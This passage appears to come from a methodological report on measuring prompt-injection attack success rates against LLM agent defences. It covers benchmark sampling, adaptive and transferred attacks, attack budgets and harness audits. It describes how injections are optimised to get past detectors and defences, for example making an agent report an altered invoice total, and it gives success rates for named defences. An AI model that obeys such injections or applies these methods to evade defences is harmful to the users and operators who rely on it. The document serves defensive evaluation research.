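Choosing cases because attacks succeeded against one model also makes that model a poor baseline for any other. Suppose models A and B each fail 20 of 100 cases, with 10 failures in common, so they are equally vulnerable. If a tester keeps only the 20 cases that A failed, ASR is 100% for A and 50% for B. Keeping the 20 that B failed reverses the result. Rerunning A wouldn't correct this, because it would happen even if every run were repeatable.

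The PIPETTE results show how large the error could be. Under GENETIC, Llama-3.1-8B with Meta-SecAlign had an ASR of 12.5%. Compared with Qwen3-4B's 100% during screening, this would appear to be a reduction of 87.5 points, but the reduction from undefended Llama is 5 points, or two cases. He and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing results only within the same model, for example PIPETTE with Meta-SecAlign on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer could easily make it by screening cases on a commercial model and then using that model's API result as the baseline for a defended agent built on a different model.

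*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) bars testing any model that helped create or tune its attacks, because the attacks would put that model at an unfair disadvantage. The benchmark, from the consortium MLCommons, measures jailbreaks, which are prompts that a user writes to get a model to break its own safety rules. It doesn't test agents or indirect injections, but the selection problem is the same. The team tried several settings for each attack on three models and kept the settings that succeeded most often. Some attacks also use a model to write the prompts.

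Maple and colleagues broke the rule once by accident. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B to generate its prompts, and a compressed version of the same model was among the eight systems tested. They noticed only after the runs and kept the result, with a warning that it may make the model look less robust than it is. They calculate that removing the attack could lower the model's rate of unsafe responses under attack by at most (1 − R) ÷ 10, where R is that rate as a fraction. If R were 0.2 (an invented figure), the limit would be 8 percentage points. They say removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade. But the limit covers only that attack, and Qwen2.5-7B was also one of the three models used to choose settings for the other attacks. For the next version, they plan to check the list of candidates against a record of every model used to build the attacks before testing.

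A matched baseline prevents differences between models from skewing the comparison, since both conditions use the same model. The comparison is still unfair if the testers tuned the attacks against the undefended version, because nobody has adapted those attacks to the defence.

Screening on several models makes the selection depend less on any one of them. Maple and colleagues did this when they chose the harmful requests that their attacks disguise. They ran about 12,000 candidates on 12 systems and kept only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. From these, they favoured requests that most systems had handled safely, because a jailbreak can only show an effect on a system that would otherwise respond safely. Someone testing a defence could use the same method but favour cases that break most undefended models.

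## The case for a representative sample fixed in advance

A reader who sees "5% ASR on AgentDojo" will normally assume that attacks succeeded in 5% of all AgentDojo cases. If the developers ran only some of the cases, the figure is useful to that reader only as an estimate of the result on the full benchmark. On this view, a tester who can run only 100 of the 949 cases should choose a representative sample before seeing any results.

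A stress subset can't provide that estimate, because it leaves out cases where earlier attacks failed. A representative subset includes cases where the undefended agent resists, so it can also show when a defence makes an agent more vulnerable, as Nguyen and colleagues' adaptation of Progent did. Representative subsets also let different teams estimate the same quantity, ASR over the whole benchmark, even if their samples have no cases in common.

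### Drawing the cases

In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection. The tester numbers the 949 cases, has a random number generator pick 100, and reports the share of them in which the attack succeeds. Averaged over many draws, that share equals the ASR of the whole benchmark, but a single draw can over- or underrepresent part of it. Slack has 105 cases, so it would supply about 11 of the 100 on average, but 7 or 15 wouldn't be unusual.

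A stratified sample removes this source of error. The tester splits the benchmark into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of cases at random from each. AgentDojo's suites are natural strata because ASR differs so much between them. To estimate the figure for the whole benchmark, the tester weights each suite's ASR by the suite's share of all cases and adds up the results:

estimated ASR = Σ (cases in the suite ÷ 949) × (ASR among the sampled cases in that suite)

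The table shows an invented defended agent and three ways of dividing 100 runs among the suites.

| Suite | Cases | ASR on a full run (invented) | Expected successes | Proportional sample | Equal sample | Neyman sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 560 | 5% | 28.0 | 59 | 25 | 41 |
| Banking | 144 | 30% | 43.2 | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| Travel | 140 | 20% | 28.0 | 15 | 25 | 19 |
| Slack | 105 | 50% | 52.5 | 11 | 25 | 18 |
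| Total | 949 | 16.0% | 151.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The whole benchmark gives 16.0%. A tester who runs 25 cases per suite and counts successes should expect 26.3%, because Slack then makes up 25% of the score instead of 11%. Leaving out Workspace, as Ma and colleagues did, gives 31.8%. The highest figure is almost twice the lowest, even though the agent, attack and defence are the same each time.

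Weighting brings the equal sample's result back to 16.0% on average, but it can't correct for the missing suite because there is no Workspace result to weight.

Weights can also change how effective a defence seems. A filter that stopped every Slack attack and no others would cut ASR over the whole benchmark by about a third, from 16.0% to 10.5%, but it would cut the unweighted mean of the suites by almost half, from 26.3% to 13.8%. In Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent, however, the weighting made little difference to the relative reduction.

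Neyman allocation takes more cases from suites that are large or have less predictable results, in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the suite's size and p its ASR. The tester has to guess p beforehand from a pilot or published results. The gain is modest here. The standard deviation of the estimate, which measures how much it varies between draws, is about 3.7 points for a simple random sample of 100, 3.3 for a proportional or a weighted equal sample, and 3.1 for Neyman allocation. Weighting each suite's ASR by the suite's size matters far more than choosing the best allocation.

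Weighting by case count is a convention. The Workspace suite makes up 59% of AgentDojo's cases because people wrote more attacker goals for it, and nobody has shown that 59% of real attacks target office software. A company that uses agents only for banking would want different weights. If the developers publish the result for each suite, that company can calculate its own weighted score.

Whatever the sampling method, the tester should freeze the list of cases before the first run by saving the task and goal numbers and the benchmark version, then run every condition on that list. A frozen list can still be unrepresentative. If a benchmark's developers wrote their simplest tasks first, a list like Narisetty and colleagues' first eight user tasks per suite would be easier than the benchmark as a whole. A frozen list also becomes less useful if the defence's developers keep adjusting the defence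 until it does well on those cases.

### When some runs are missing

Even a well-chosen sample can lose cases to crashes, loops or rate limits. The tester can still calculate the lowest and highest ASR that the missing runs allow, by counting them all as failed attacks and then all as successful ones. With n planned cases, s observed successes and m missing results, the bounds are:

s ÷ n and (s + m) ÷ n

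In the earlier invented example of 200 cases, with 15 successful attacks and 50 runs lost to loops, the bounds are 7.5% and 32.5%. They account only for uncertainty from the missing runs. Uncertainty from chance in which cases were sampled requires a separate calculation, a confidence interval.

Applying the same method to the table's missing Workspace suite gives bounds of 13.0% and 72.0%, so a tester can infer very little about the whole benchmark from the other three suites without assuming something about Workspace.

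In April 2025, OpenAI gave one of these bounds for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 problems in which a model must fix a fault in real software. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives GPT‑4.1's score as 54.6%, but this covers only 477 problems, because the solutions to the other 23 wouldn't run on OpenAI's infrastructure. The announcement also gives the score with all 23 counted as failures, 52.1%, and lists the omitted problems in a footnote. Counting all 23 as solved would give 56.7%.

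Those bounds are narrow enough to rank GPT-4.1 above the next best model in OpenAI's results, o3-mini, which scored 49.3%. If o3-mini had solved all 23 missing problems and GPT-4.1 none of them, o3-mini would have reached 51.6%, still just behind GPT-4.1. This assumes that both models ran the same 477 problems, as the footnote implies.

Such gaps are fairly common, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by the research organisation Epoch AI to its own runs of the benchmark. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then fixed the faulty problems and used all 500 for later models.

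Counting missing cases as failures is cautious for a coding score, but a cautious ASR for a defence counts them as successful attacks, because any of them might have been one. A developer who copied OpenAI's method literally and scored every missing attack as zero would report the lowest, and so most flattering, ASR possible.

### A test on 512 images

Research on image classifiers directly tests whether a random sample gives nearly the same result as a full run. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues defended classifiers against images that an attacker has altered slightly to get them mislabelled. Their defence adds random noise to an image and removes it with a generative model, which should also remove the attacker's changes. Attacking this defence takes a lot of computation because each step of the attack usually has to run the generative model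 50 to 150 times, so they measured accuracy under attack on a fixed random subset of 512 images. They ran most earlier defences on the same subset.

For 25 of those earlier results, the public leaderboard RobustBench already had scores on the whole test set. The subset score was within 1.5 percentage points of the leaderboard score in 16 of the 25. The largest gap was 3.0 points, for a defence that scored 56.2% on the full set and 59.2% on the subset.

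Nie and colleagues conclude that the relative performance of the defences didn't change. Their figures almost support this, but three pairs of defences grouped under the same type of classifier swapped places. Each pair was less than a point apart on the full set. A subset of this size can separate a good defence from a mediocre one, but it can't rank defences with such close scores.

The errors also tended to go in the same direction. In one group of 11 results for the same dataset and type of attack, 10 showed higher accuracy on the subset than on the leaderboard. The 512 images were probably a little easier than average, which would have helped nearly every defence. This is a good reason to run all defences on the same fixed list, since an easy sample then distorts the differences between them less than it distorts their individual scores.

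The result applies only partly to agents. A sample of 512 cases would be more than half of AgentDojo, and because AgentDojo's cases share user tasks and attacker goals, they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images.

### When there is nothing to defend against

The main objection to representative sampling is that a faithful sample of an easy benchmark will also be easy. Song, Du and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with AgentDojo in *GRAD*, their paper on a detector for attacks spread over several of an agent's actions. As a separate check, they measured how often attacks succeed against an undefended agent running on DeepSeek Flash. They froze a list of 35 user tasks and made 70 attacked runs, 10 in Banking and 20 in each of the other suites.

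One of the 70 attacks succeeded, in Slack, giving an ASR of 1.43%. The injected text reached the model in every run, and the agent completed 34 of the 35 user tasks when there was no attack. The low ASR therefore wasn't due to injections failing to reach the model or to an agent that couldn't complete the tasks.

A perfect defence could have prevented only that one attack. At this rate, a tester would need about 700 undefended runs to expect ten successful attacks.

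Song and colleagues chose the attack configurations in numerical order, which they say limited the range of attacker goals, so a random sample might have given a somewhat higher ASR. But their second set of runs covered user tasks more broadly and showed no greater vulnerability. It paired all 97 user tasks with one attacker goal per suite and used an adapted version of one of AgentDojo's own attacks. None of the 94 recorded runs showed a successful attack. Three runs never started and another hit its budget limit, so they give a lower bound of 0%, which counts those four as failed attacks, and an upper bound of 4.12%, which counts them as successful. Even if the upper bound were the true rate, a defence could lower it by only about four percentage points.

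Song and colleagues tested GRAD itself in a different simulated environment. With DeepSeek Flash as the model, attacks succeeded in 7 of 20 runs against the undefended agent and in none with GRAD. GRAD also reduced the number of harmless tasks completed from 20 to 15 out of 20. This test has enough successful attacks to show an effect, but its 20 attacked runs consist of four families of attack repeated five times each. The researchers call it exploratory because they had already used the same cases in an earlier round.

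A supporter of representative sampling could fairly reply that 1.43% is a useful result, because a company can learn from it that this model probably doesn't need protection from these particular attacks. But the result doesn't help anyone choose between two defences, and it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

Stratified sampling offers a partial way out. A tester can use a screening run to divide cases into those where the attack succeeded and those where it failed, and then sample the first group more heavily. Suppose the attack succeeds in 19 of 100 cases during screening. The tester reruns all 19, adds a random 27 of the other 81, and counts each of those 27 three times. On the invented benchmark from the previous section, the tester should expect about 10.7 successes among the 19 and 2.8 among the 27:

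10.7 + 3 × 2.8 ≈ 19 successes per 100 cases

This method matches the true ASR of 19.2% with 46 new runs instead of 100. Luck in the screening run doesn't bias the estimate, because the tester uses that run only to form the groups and takes every result from the new runs. The same sample already contains a stress subset for comparing defences. But the method needs some successful attacks to begin with, and Song and colleagues had only one.

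### A benchmark is a sample too

Even a complete run is only as informative as the benchmark. OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, and running all 500 problems instead of 477 wouldn't have fixed those tests.

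Another weakness of injection benchmarks is that they cover only some kinds of attack. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) classify injections along nine dimensions with two categories each.

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Source | The system treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One injected text contains the whole attack, or several texts work together |
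| Visibility | The user could see the text, or it is hidden |
| Interpretability | A person could read it directly, or would have to decode or translate it |
| Conditionality | It applies at once, or only if some condition holds |
| Agent state | It affects the current task, or changes memory or settings that the agent keeps |
| Topic | It is unrelated to the user's task, or related to it |
| Intended effect | It changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content |
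| User's task | It disrupts the task, or leaves it intact |

They applied this scheme to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on attacks that are visible, readable, unconditional, contained in one text and limited to the current task. Taking the dimensions two at a time gives 144 combinations of categories, and 19 of them (13%) don't appear in any of the benchmarks. Of the 36 combinations that pair two less common categories, 15 are missing. A random sample from any of these benchmarks would have the same gaps.

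Size doesn't guarantee variety either. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition to attack an email assistant, contains 208,095 different attacks built around four scenarios, so even a random sample of thousands would cover only those four.

Chang and colleagues also show how much a representative sample can miss. They drew one attacker goal at random for each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite, which amounts to a sample stratified by user task. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, with or without a defence. They then had another model rewrite each case so that the injection was conditional, related to the user's task and aimed only at the content of the agent's actions. Such an attack might try to make the agent report a lower total for an invoice it is already summarising.

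Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to one, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the user tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, and a small classifier each allowed three attacks. Utility under attack was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier. On the original cases, no attacks succeeded against any of these defences.

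The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Chang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had done so well on the original 40 cases, and the rewriting could change the user's task as well as the injection. The 17.5% is also not an estimate of how common such attacks are in practice. But the result does show that a model can have an ASR of zero on a fair sample of Workspace and still have a weakness that the suite doesn't test.

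There is no list of all possible injections from which to draw a better sample of attacks. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, MetaPI, that instead generates injections from benchmarks of ordinary agent performance. The tool first runs the agent without an attack and records what the agent reads and does. A language model then identifies text that an outsider could control, chooses a place for the injection and invents an attacker's goal. By default, MetaPI randomly generates two goals per task, one that alters an action the agent already has to take and another that adds a new action.

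The attack's goal must also exceed the authority of whoever controls the text. For example, a company can put a higher amount on its own invoice, so an agent that pays that amount hasn't fallen for an injection, but it has if an unrelated email changed the amount. After these checks, MetaPI refines the wording of the attack over up to 12 rounds and runs it in the original environment.

Wang and colleagues started with 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks, which cover personal assistants, customer service and command-line work. They ended up with 183 attacks on 107 of the 150 tasks. Without a defence, ASR was between 44% and 50% on each benchmark, so there were many successful attacks for a defence to prevent. These rates aren't directly comparable with Song and colleagues' 1.43%, because MetaPI optimises its attacks and counts some as successful once the agent requests the harmful action,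 even if the action fails.

Random generation makes it harder for developers to pick cases that suit their defence, but it doesn't make the cases representative of real attacks. A language model generates the goals, so they reflect whatever it tends to produce. The losses were also uneven, with attacks covering 46 of the 50 customer-service tasks but only 24 of the 50 command-line tasks.

The choice of benchmark still affected which defence looked better. Spotlighting, which changes the prompt to set untrusted text apart, cut ASR from 45.9% to 20.0% in customer service but only from 44.4% to 37.8% in command-line work. DataSentinel, a detector, cut it only from 45.9% to 43.5% in customer service but from 44.4% to 28.9% in command-line work. Representative samples from the two benchmarks would therefore probably have favoured different defences.

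## The case for fewer cases and stronger attacks

A tester can choose a stress subset or a representative one and still run only static attacks on it, whereas real attackers can reword a failed injection and try again. Some researchers therefore argue that a small test with an attacker who learns from failure is more useful than a full run of static attacks.

When Nasr and colleagues ran one of AgentDojo's static attacks on GPT-5 Mini, ASR was 0% both without a defence and with each of seven defences. So the test couldn't distinguish the defences from each other or from no defence, and running more cases would only have made the 0% estimate more precise. When they let an automated attacker revise its injections, ASR rose to 75% without a defence and to between 47% and 81% with one.

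Static attacks also lose value as they age. Ma and colleagues point out that AgentDojo's injections have been public since 2024, so newer models have probably seen similar text in training. A filter can learn to recognise the wording of these injections without learning to recognise others. Debenedetti and colleagues called the attacks in the first release relatively simple, and designed the benchmark so that others could add stronger ones.

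### How an adaptive test works

In an adaptive attack, the attacker proposes an injection, runs the agent on it, observes what happens and revises the injection, repeating until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. The attacker may be a person, but in most published tests it is a language model. The table compares three automated tests on AgentDojo.

| Test | Budget | Feedback to the attacker | Where one injection has to work |
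|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search attack | Up to 800 tries per case | The agent's output, a score from 1 to 10 from another model, and any detector's verdict | One case |
| Ma and colleagues | Six revisions per attacker goal and location | The share of attempts that succeeded | Every user task that reads that location |
| *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, TAP attack | A search up to five rounds deep, repeated four times | The agent's response and tool calls, and a score from another model | One case, or many cases at once |

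These budgets are in different units. Ma and colleagues run each revised injection on several user tasks, so six revisions take more than six agent runs.

An attacker needs more than a plain yes or no to know which failed injections came close. Without that feedback, according to Nasr and colleagues, the search is essentially random guessing, so they add a score. Ma and colleagues get a more gradual signal by counting successes across several user tasks. They also tried showing the attacker the defence's internal scores, but this didn't help much.

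A model's score can guide the search for attacks, but it shouldn't be used to judge whether an attack worked. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, only 52.3% of the attacks that the scoring model judged successful against Qwen3-4B actually succeeded. The reported ASR therefore comes from AgentDojo's own checks.

### Twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

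Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero, using the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. They tested eight of the defences on the 80 AgentDojo cases from Slack, Travel and Workspace, using both a search attack driven by a language model and human attackers.

The table shows ASR under the static attack and then under the search attack. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

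| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% |
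| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% |

The eighth defence, Meta-SecAlign, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3 70B, so the undefended Llama is its natural baseline. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 35% to 5% under the static attack, but only from 100% to 96% under the search attack.

The other four defences were tested on different benchmarks. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and in 98% of cases against RPO. A gradient-based attack on RPO succeeded in 96%. Against DataSentinel, the attacker model made the target model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. Circuit Breakers and RPO are mainly defences against jailbreaks, so their results provide little evidence about agents. Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers aren't necessarily comparable across defences.

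The undefended rows are especially useful because the same search ran against each model with and without a defence. The comparison shows that most of these defences gave Gemini and Llama little protection. PIGuard did best, but it cut Gemini's benign utility from 74% to 39%.

The results for GPT-5 Mini are more favourable to the defences than the paper's conclusion. Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-based defences give no more robustness than the undefended model. Yet Spotlighting lowered GPT-5 Mini's ASR from 75% to 47%, about 22 of the 80 cases, with no loss of benign utility. Some of this drop could be due to chance, since they ran one search per case and say that results vary a lot between searches. They also expect a bigger budget to raise ASR against GPT-5 Mini. Even so, Spotlighting seems to have made attacks harder at an equal budget.

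More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. The participants and the search attack both tried 29 combinations of case, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them. The best participant to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%. The search attack's success rate therefore understates what skilled people can do.

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested don't include CaMeL, the tool filter or others that plan the agent's actions before it reads untrusted data. They skipped these because an injection can't change the plan, so the attack would be bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. They note that these defences fit fewer tasks and reduce utility. But their finding that all 12 defences failed covers only prompts, trained models and detectors, and doesn't extend to defences that restrict what an agent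 can do.

### AutoDojo's cheaper attacker

Ma and colleagues included that group. They also think the attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* is stronger than most real attackers, who can't see a detector's scores and may not know which defence is running. Their own attacker sees only whether its injections succeed.

The first version of AutoDojo, from June 2026, tested nine defences on five models. The later version drops prompt sandwiching and adds CaMeL and ROPE, both of which restrict where the arguments of a tool call may come from. Both versions use the 389 cases in AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites. The later one adds 560 cases from AgentDyn's GitHub, Shopping and DailyLife suites. These are the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini in the later version:

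| Defence | ASR, static attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder of the user's request | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
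| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard removes sentences that look like injections. It stopped every static attack, but six revisions of the attack raised ASR to 28.0%. Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE limit what the agent can do, and AutoDojo's highest ASR against any of them in the table is 7.7%. That doesn't prove they would resist a stronger attacker, because Ma and colleagues kept the attacker's goal fixed. They say the natural way to get past such defences is to change the goal to resemble something the user might plausibly want.

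The risk also depended on how much the user left open. Ma and colleagues sort user tasks into three types:

- In a fully specified task, the user names the action and all its details, or only asks the agent to read something.
- In a param-open task, the user names the action but leaves some details to outside content, such as the amount on a bill.
- In an action-open task, the user leaves the action itself to outside content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

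In the first version, PIGuard's ASR on action-open tasks was 64.3%. In these tasks, the agent expects to find instructions in what it reads, so an injected instruction need not look out of place. But this figure comes from only 42 cases across six user tasks, and it depends on how Ma and colleagues label them. The later version counts only 24 cases as action-open, and PIGuard's ASR on those is 54.2%. In both versions, the action-open ASR is higher than the overall ASR of 28.0%, but the ten-point change from relabelling is a good reason not to rely on the exact number.

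AutoDojo did worse than the static attack in five of the table's eleven rows, including the one without a defence. The gap is even larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, where the ASR was 50.4% under the static attack and 34.7% under AutoDojo. This is partly because AutoDojo starts from existing attacks but has to return a newly written injection, even if one of the originals worked better. Ma and colleagues chose this rule to measure what the revisions add, and they acknowledge that a real attacker would use whichever injection worked best. The AutoDojo column therefore gives a lower bound on the risk. A tester who wants to estimate that risk should also run the static attack and count a case as broken if either attack succeeds.

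### Developing attacks on one set of cases and testing them on another

CAISI used a different method to check that an attack wasn't just fitted to its test cases. In work published in January 2025, its staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. They developed new attacks on a random subset of Workspace user tasks and measured them on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack had an ASR of 11%, while the strongest new one reached 81%.

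Without held-out tasks, the new figure could have been too high because of luck. Suppose a team writes 20 injections, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tries each one on the same ten cases. If the results are independent, there is a 96% chance that the best injection succeeds in at least five cases, and a 62% chance that it succeeds in at least six. The team would report 50% or 60% for an attack that works 30% of the time. This is regression to the mean again, but now the tester is selecting attacks instead of cases. Running the winning injection on new cases gives an unbiased figure.

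Testing on held-out tasks also simulates an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask. Someone who plants text in a shared document, for example, may not know which request will lead an agent to read it. CAISI's new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three suites, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting either.

Attacks don't always transfer this well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested injections that an automated attacker wrote to work across 18 cases from Workspace, Banking and Slack. Against GPT-5, these injections worked at least as well on new combinations of tasks from those suites as on the original cases, but their ASR fell to 0% in Travel, a suite the attacker had never seen. Against Qwen3-4B, they were nearly as effective in Travel. A random split within one suite, like CAISI's, tests whether an attack works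 on new requests, while holding out a whole suite tests whether it works in a new setting.

By contrast, Nasr and colleagues search for a separate injection for each case and score it on the same case. This is a fair test of a defense against an attacker who knows the user's request and can practice on it beforehand, but their 80 results don't show how well any single injection would work on other cases.

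The rise from 11% to 81% measures how much stronger the attack became, because CAISI didn't test a separate defence. It also shows that a static baseline can be misleading, since a defence tested only with existing attacks could have lowered this model's ASR by at most 11 points.

### Budgets and equal effort

The main weakness of adaptive testing is that the result depends on how hard the attacker tries. Suppose tries are independent, and each succeeds 5% of the time without a defence and 1% with it. The chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on each try.

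| Tries per case (invented example) | ASR, no defence | ASR, defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 76% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63.4% | 36% |
| 500 | 100.0% | 99.3% | Under 1% |

Every row tests the same defence, but a developer or a critic could truthfully report either that it stops 80% of attacks or that it fails almost every time, depending on which row they cite.

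Real cases differ more than this. When CAISI repeated attacks for five attacker goals 25 times each, without revising them, the average ASR rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on every try, nearly all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries. So some attacks must fail almost every time, and an attacker would have to change those to have much chance of success.

The attacker's skill matters as much as the number of tries. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* replaced GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5 as the attacker and changed nothing else. The ASR of injections written for many cases rose from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. A defence may therefore look worse a year later only because the attacker model has improved.

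These differences make it hard to compare adaptive results between papers. The ASR against PIGuard ranges from 49% to 71% in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but from 0.8% to 28.0% in Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. The two teams used different models, suites, budgets and feedback, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the attacker.

Within one evaluation, the remedy is to spend equal effort attacking each system. The tester starts a fresh search for attacks on the undefended system and another on the defended one, with the same cases, attacker model, stopping rule, and number of tries and restarts. Counting tries is better than counting money, because a defence like Progent makes each run more expensive, so the same budget would buy fewer attacks on the defended agent.

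Breaking this rule can make a defence look better or worse than it is. In the invented example, giving the attacker 100 tries without the defence but only 10 with it would make ASR seem to fall from 99.4% to 9.6%. A more likely mistake would be to attack the defended stack 100 times per case but take the API baseline from a single static run. The stack would have an ASR of 63.4% and the API 5.0%, so a useful defence would appear to make the model far more vulnerable.

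The human competition shows how hard it is to equalise effort between people. Nasr and colleagues gave participants the same case with and without PromptGuard, without telling them that a defence might be present. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. Participants decided how often to submit, and a prize for the shortest successful injection gave them a reason to continue after their first success. The share of successful submissions therefore depends on who kept trying as well as on the defence.

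### What a transferred attack can show

Testers who lack the resources to search for injections against each system separately sometimes use a transferred attack, in which they develop injections against one system and replay them on another. If the attack succeeds, it proves that the second system is vulnerable, but if it fails, the second system may be safe or the injections may not suit it.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how much less effective attacks can be on models they weren't optimised for. Injections optimised with Qwen3-4B's gradients had an ASR on that model of 47.5% when written for many cases and 61.3% when written for one. Their ASR was between about 22% and 36% on three larger Qwen models, and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a search aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded at least once in 30% of the 80 cases,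 with an average ASR of 4.7%, so the failed transfer would have been poor evidence that GPT-5 was safe.

A transferred attack can also change how much a defence seems to help. Ma and colleagues used an attack called RLHammer, which they had trained against a small version of Meta-SecAlign, on GPT-4o-mini with and without PIGuard:

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 58.6% | 0.0% |
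| RLHammer, transferred | 15.4% | 11.3% |
| AutoDojo, separate search for each condition | 52.4% | 28.0% |

PIGuard appears to stop everything in the first row, about a quarter of attacks in the second and nearly half in the third. The transferred attack showed that PIGuard could fail, which the static attack had not. But it was also weak against the undefended model, so it isn't a good measure of how much protection PIGuard adds. The third row is the fairest comparison because the attacker had the same budget with and without PIGuard.

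The same caution applies when a developer tunes attacks against a defended stack and replays them on an unprotected API. The API may do well only because nobody has adapted the attacks to it. Transferred attacks are still realistic for an attacker who can't query the target and has to develop them on another model. A developer who reports such a test should name the system used to develop the attacks, since only that system faced attacks tuned to it.

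## Cases that ran but measured nothing

If a bug stops the harness from planting injections, every attack fails and ASR is 0% with or without the defence, however many cases the tester runs. Some researchers therefore put validity before sample size. In their view, a case should count only if the injection could reach the model, the agent could do the user's task, and the scorer could tell the attack from normal work.

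### Shaw's audit

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited one prompt-injection benchmark, which the paper doesn't name, and found four defects in the benchmark's harness. None caused a crash or an obviously wrong number.

The first defect was in payload delivery. Each attack scenario had a free-text description of where to plant its injection, but the harness planted it only if the description matched one of four phrases in its code. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning. It failed to deliver 39 of the 43 payloads but still ran all 43 scenarios and counted them as attacks. According to Shaw, the results really described one static payload repeated dozens of times.

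The scorer also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent did with it and even if the user's task needed the same tool. For example, a user might ask the agent to check suppliers' names in a database, while an injection tells it to look up their bank details there. An agent that ignored the injection would still query the database, and the scorer would record a successful attack.

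Shaw measured this error by scoring the same 258 attacked runs twice. ASR was 21.7% (56 runs) when any use of the target tool counted as a success, but 1.2% (3 runs) when the scorer also checked the arguments of the call. The other 53 successes were false positives. The runs combine two models, each with and without defences, so neither figure is the ASR of a particular agent.

The third defect made defences look too strict. All the scenarios shared a few emails and files and one database table, so some user tasks asked for files that didn't exist. When the agent failed these tasks, the harness recorded a false rejection, as if the defence had blocked legitimate work. Even the agent without a defence had a high false rejection rate. The fourth defect was that the harness saved only percentages, so nobody could find the other three from the results. Shaw found them by comparing the code with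 the data.

| Defect | With the defect | Corrected | Shaw's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness didn't plant most injections | 4 of 43 planted | 43 of 43 planted | Each scenario gives an exact location, and the run stops if it doesn't exist |
| Scorer ignored the arguments of tool calls | ASR 21.7% | ASR 1.2% | The tool and its arguments must both match the attacker's goal in a single call |
| Harness blamed the defence for other failures | 10.3% false rejections | 6.7% false rejections | Each scenario has its own mailbox, files and database |
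| Harness saved no record of individual runs | No figure | No figure | Every run saves its tool calls, arguments, results and blocked calls |

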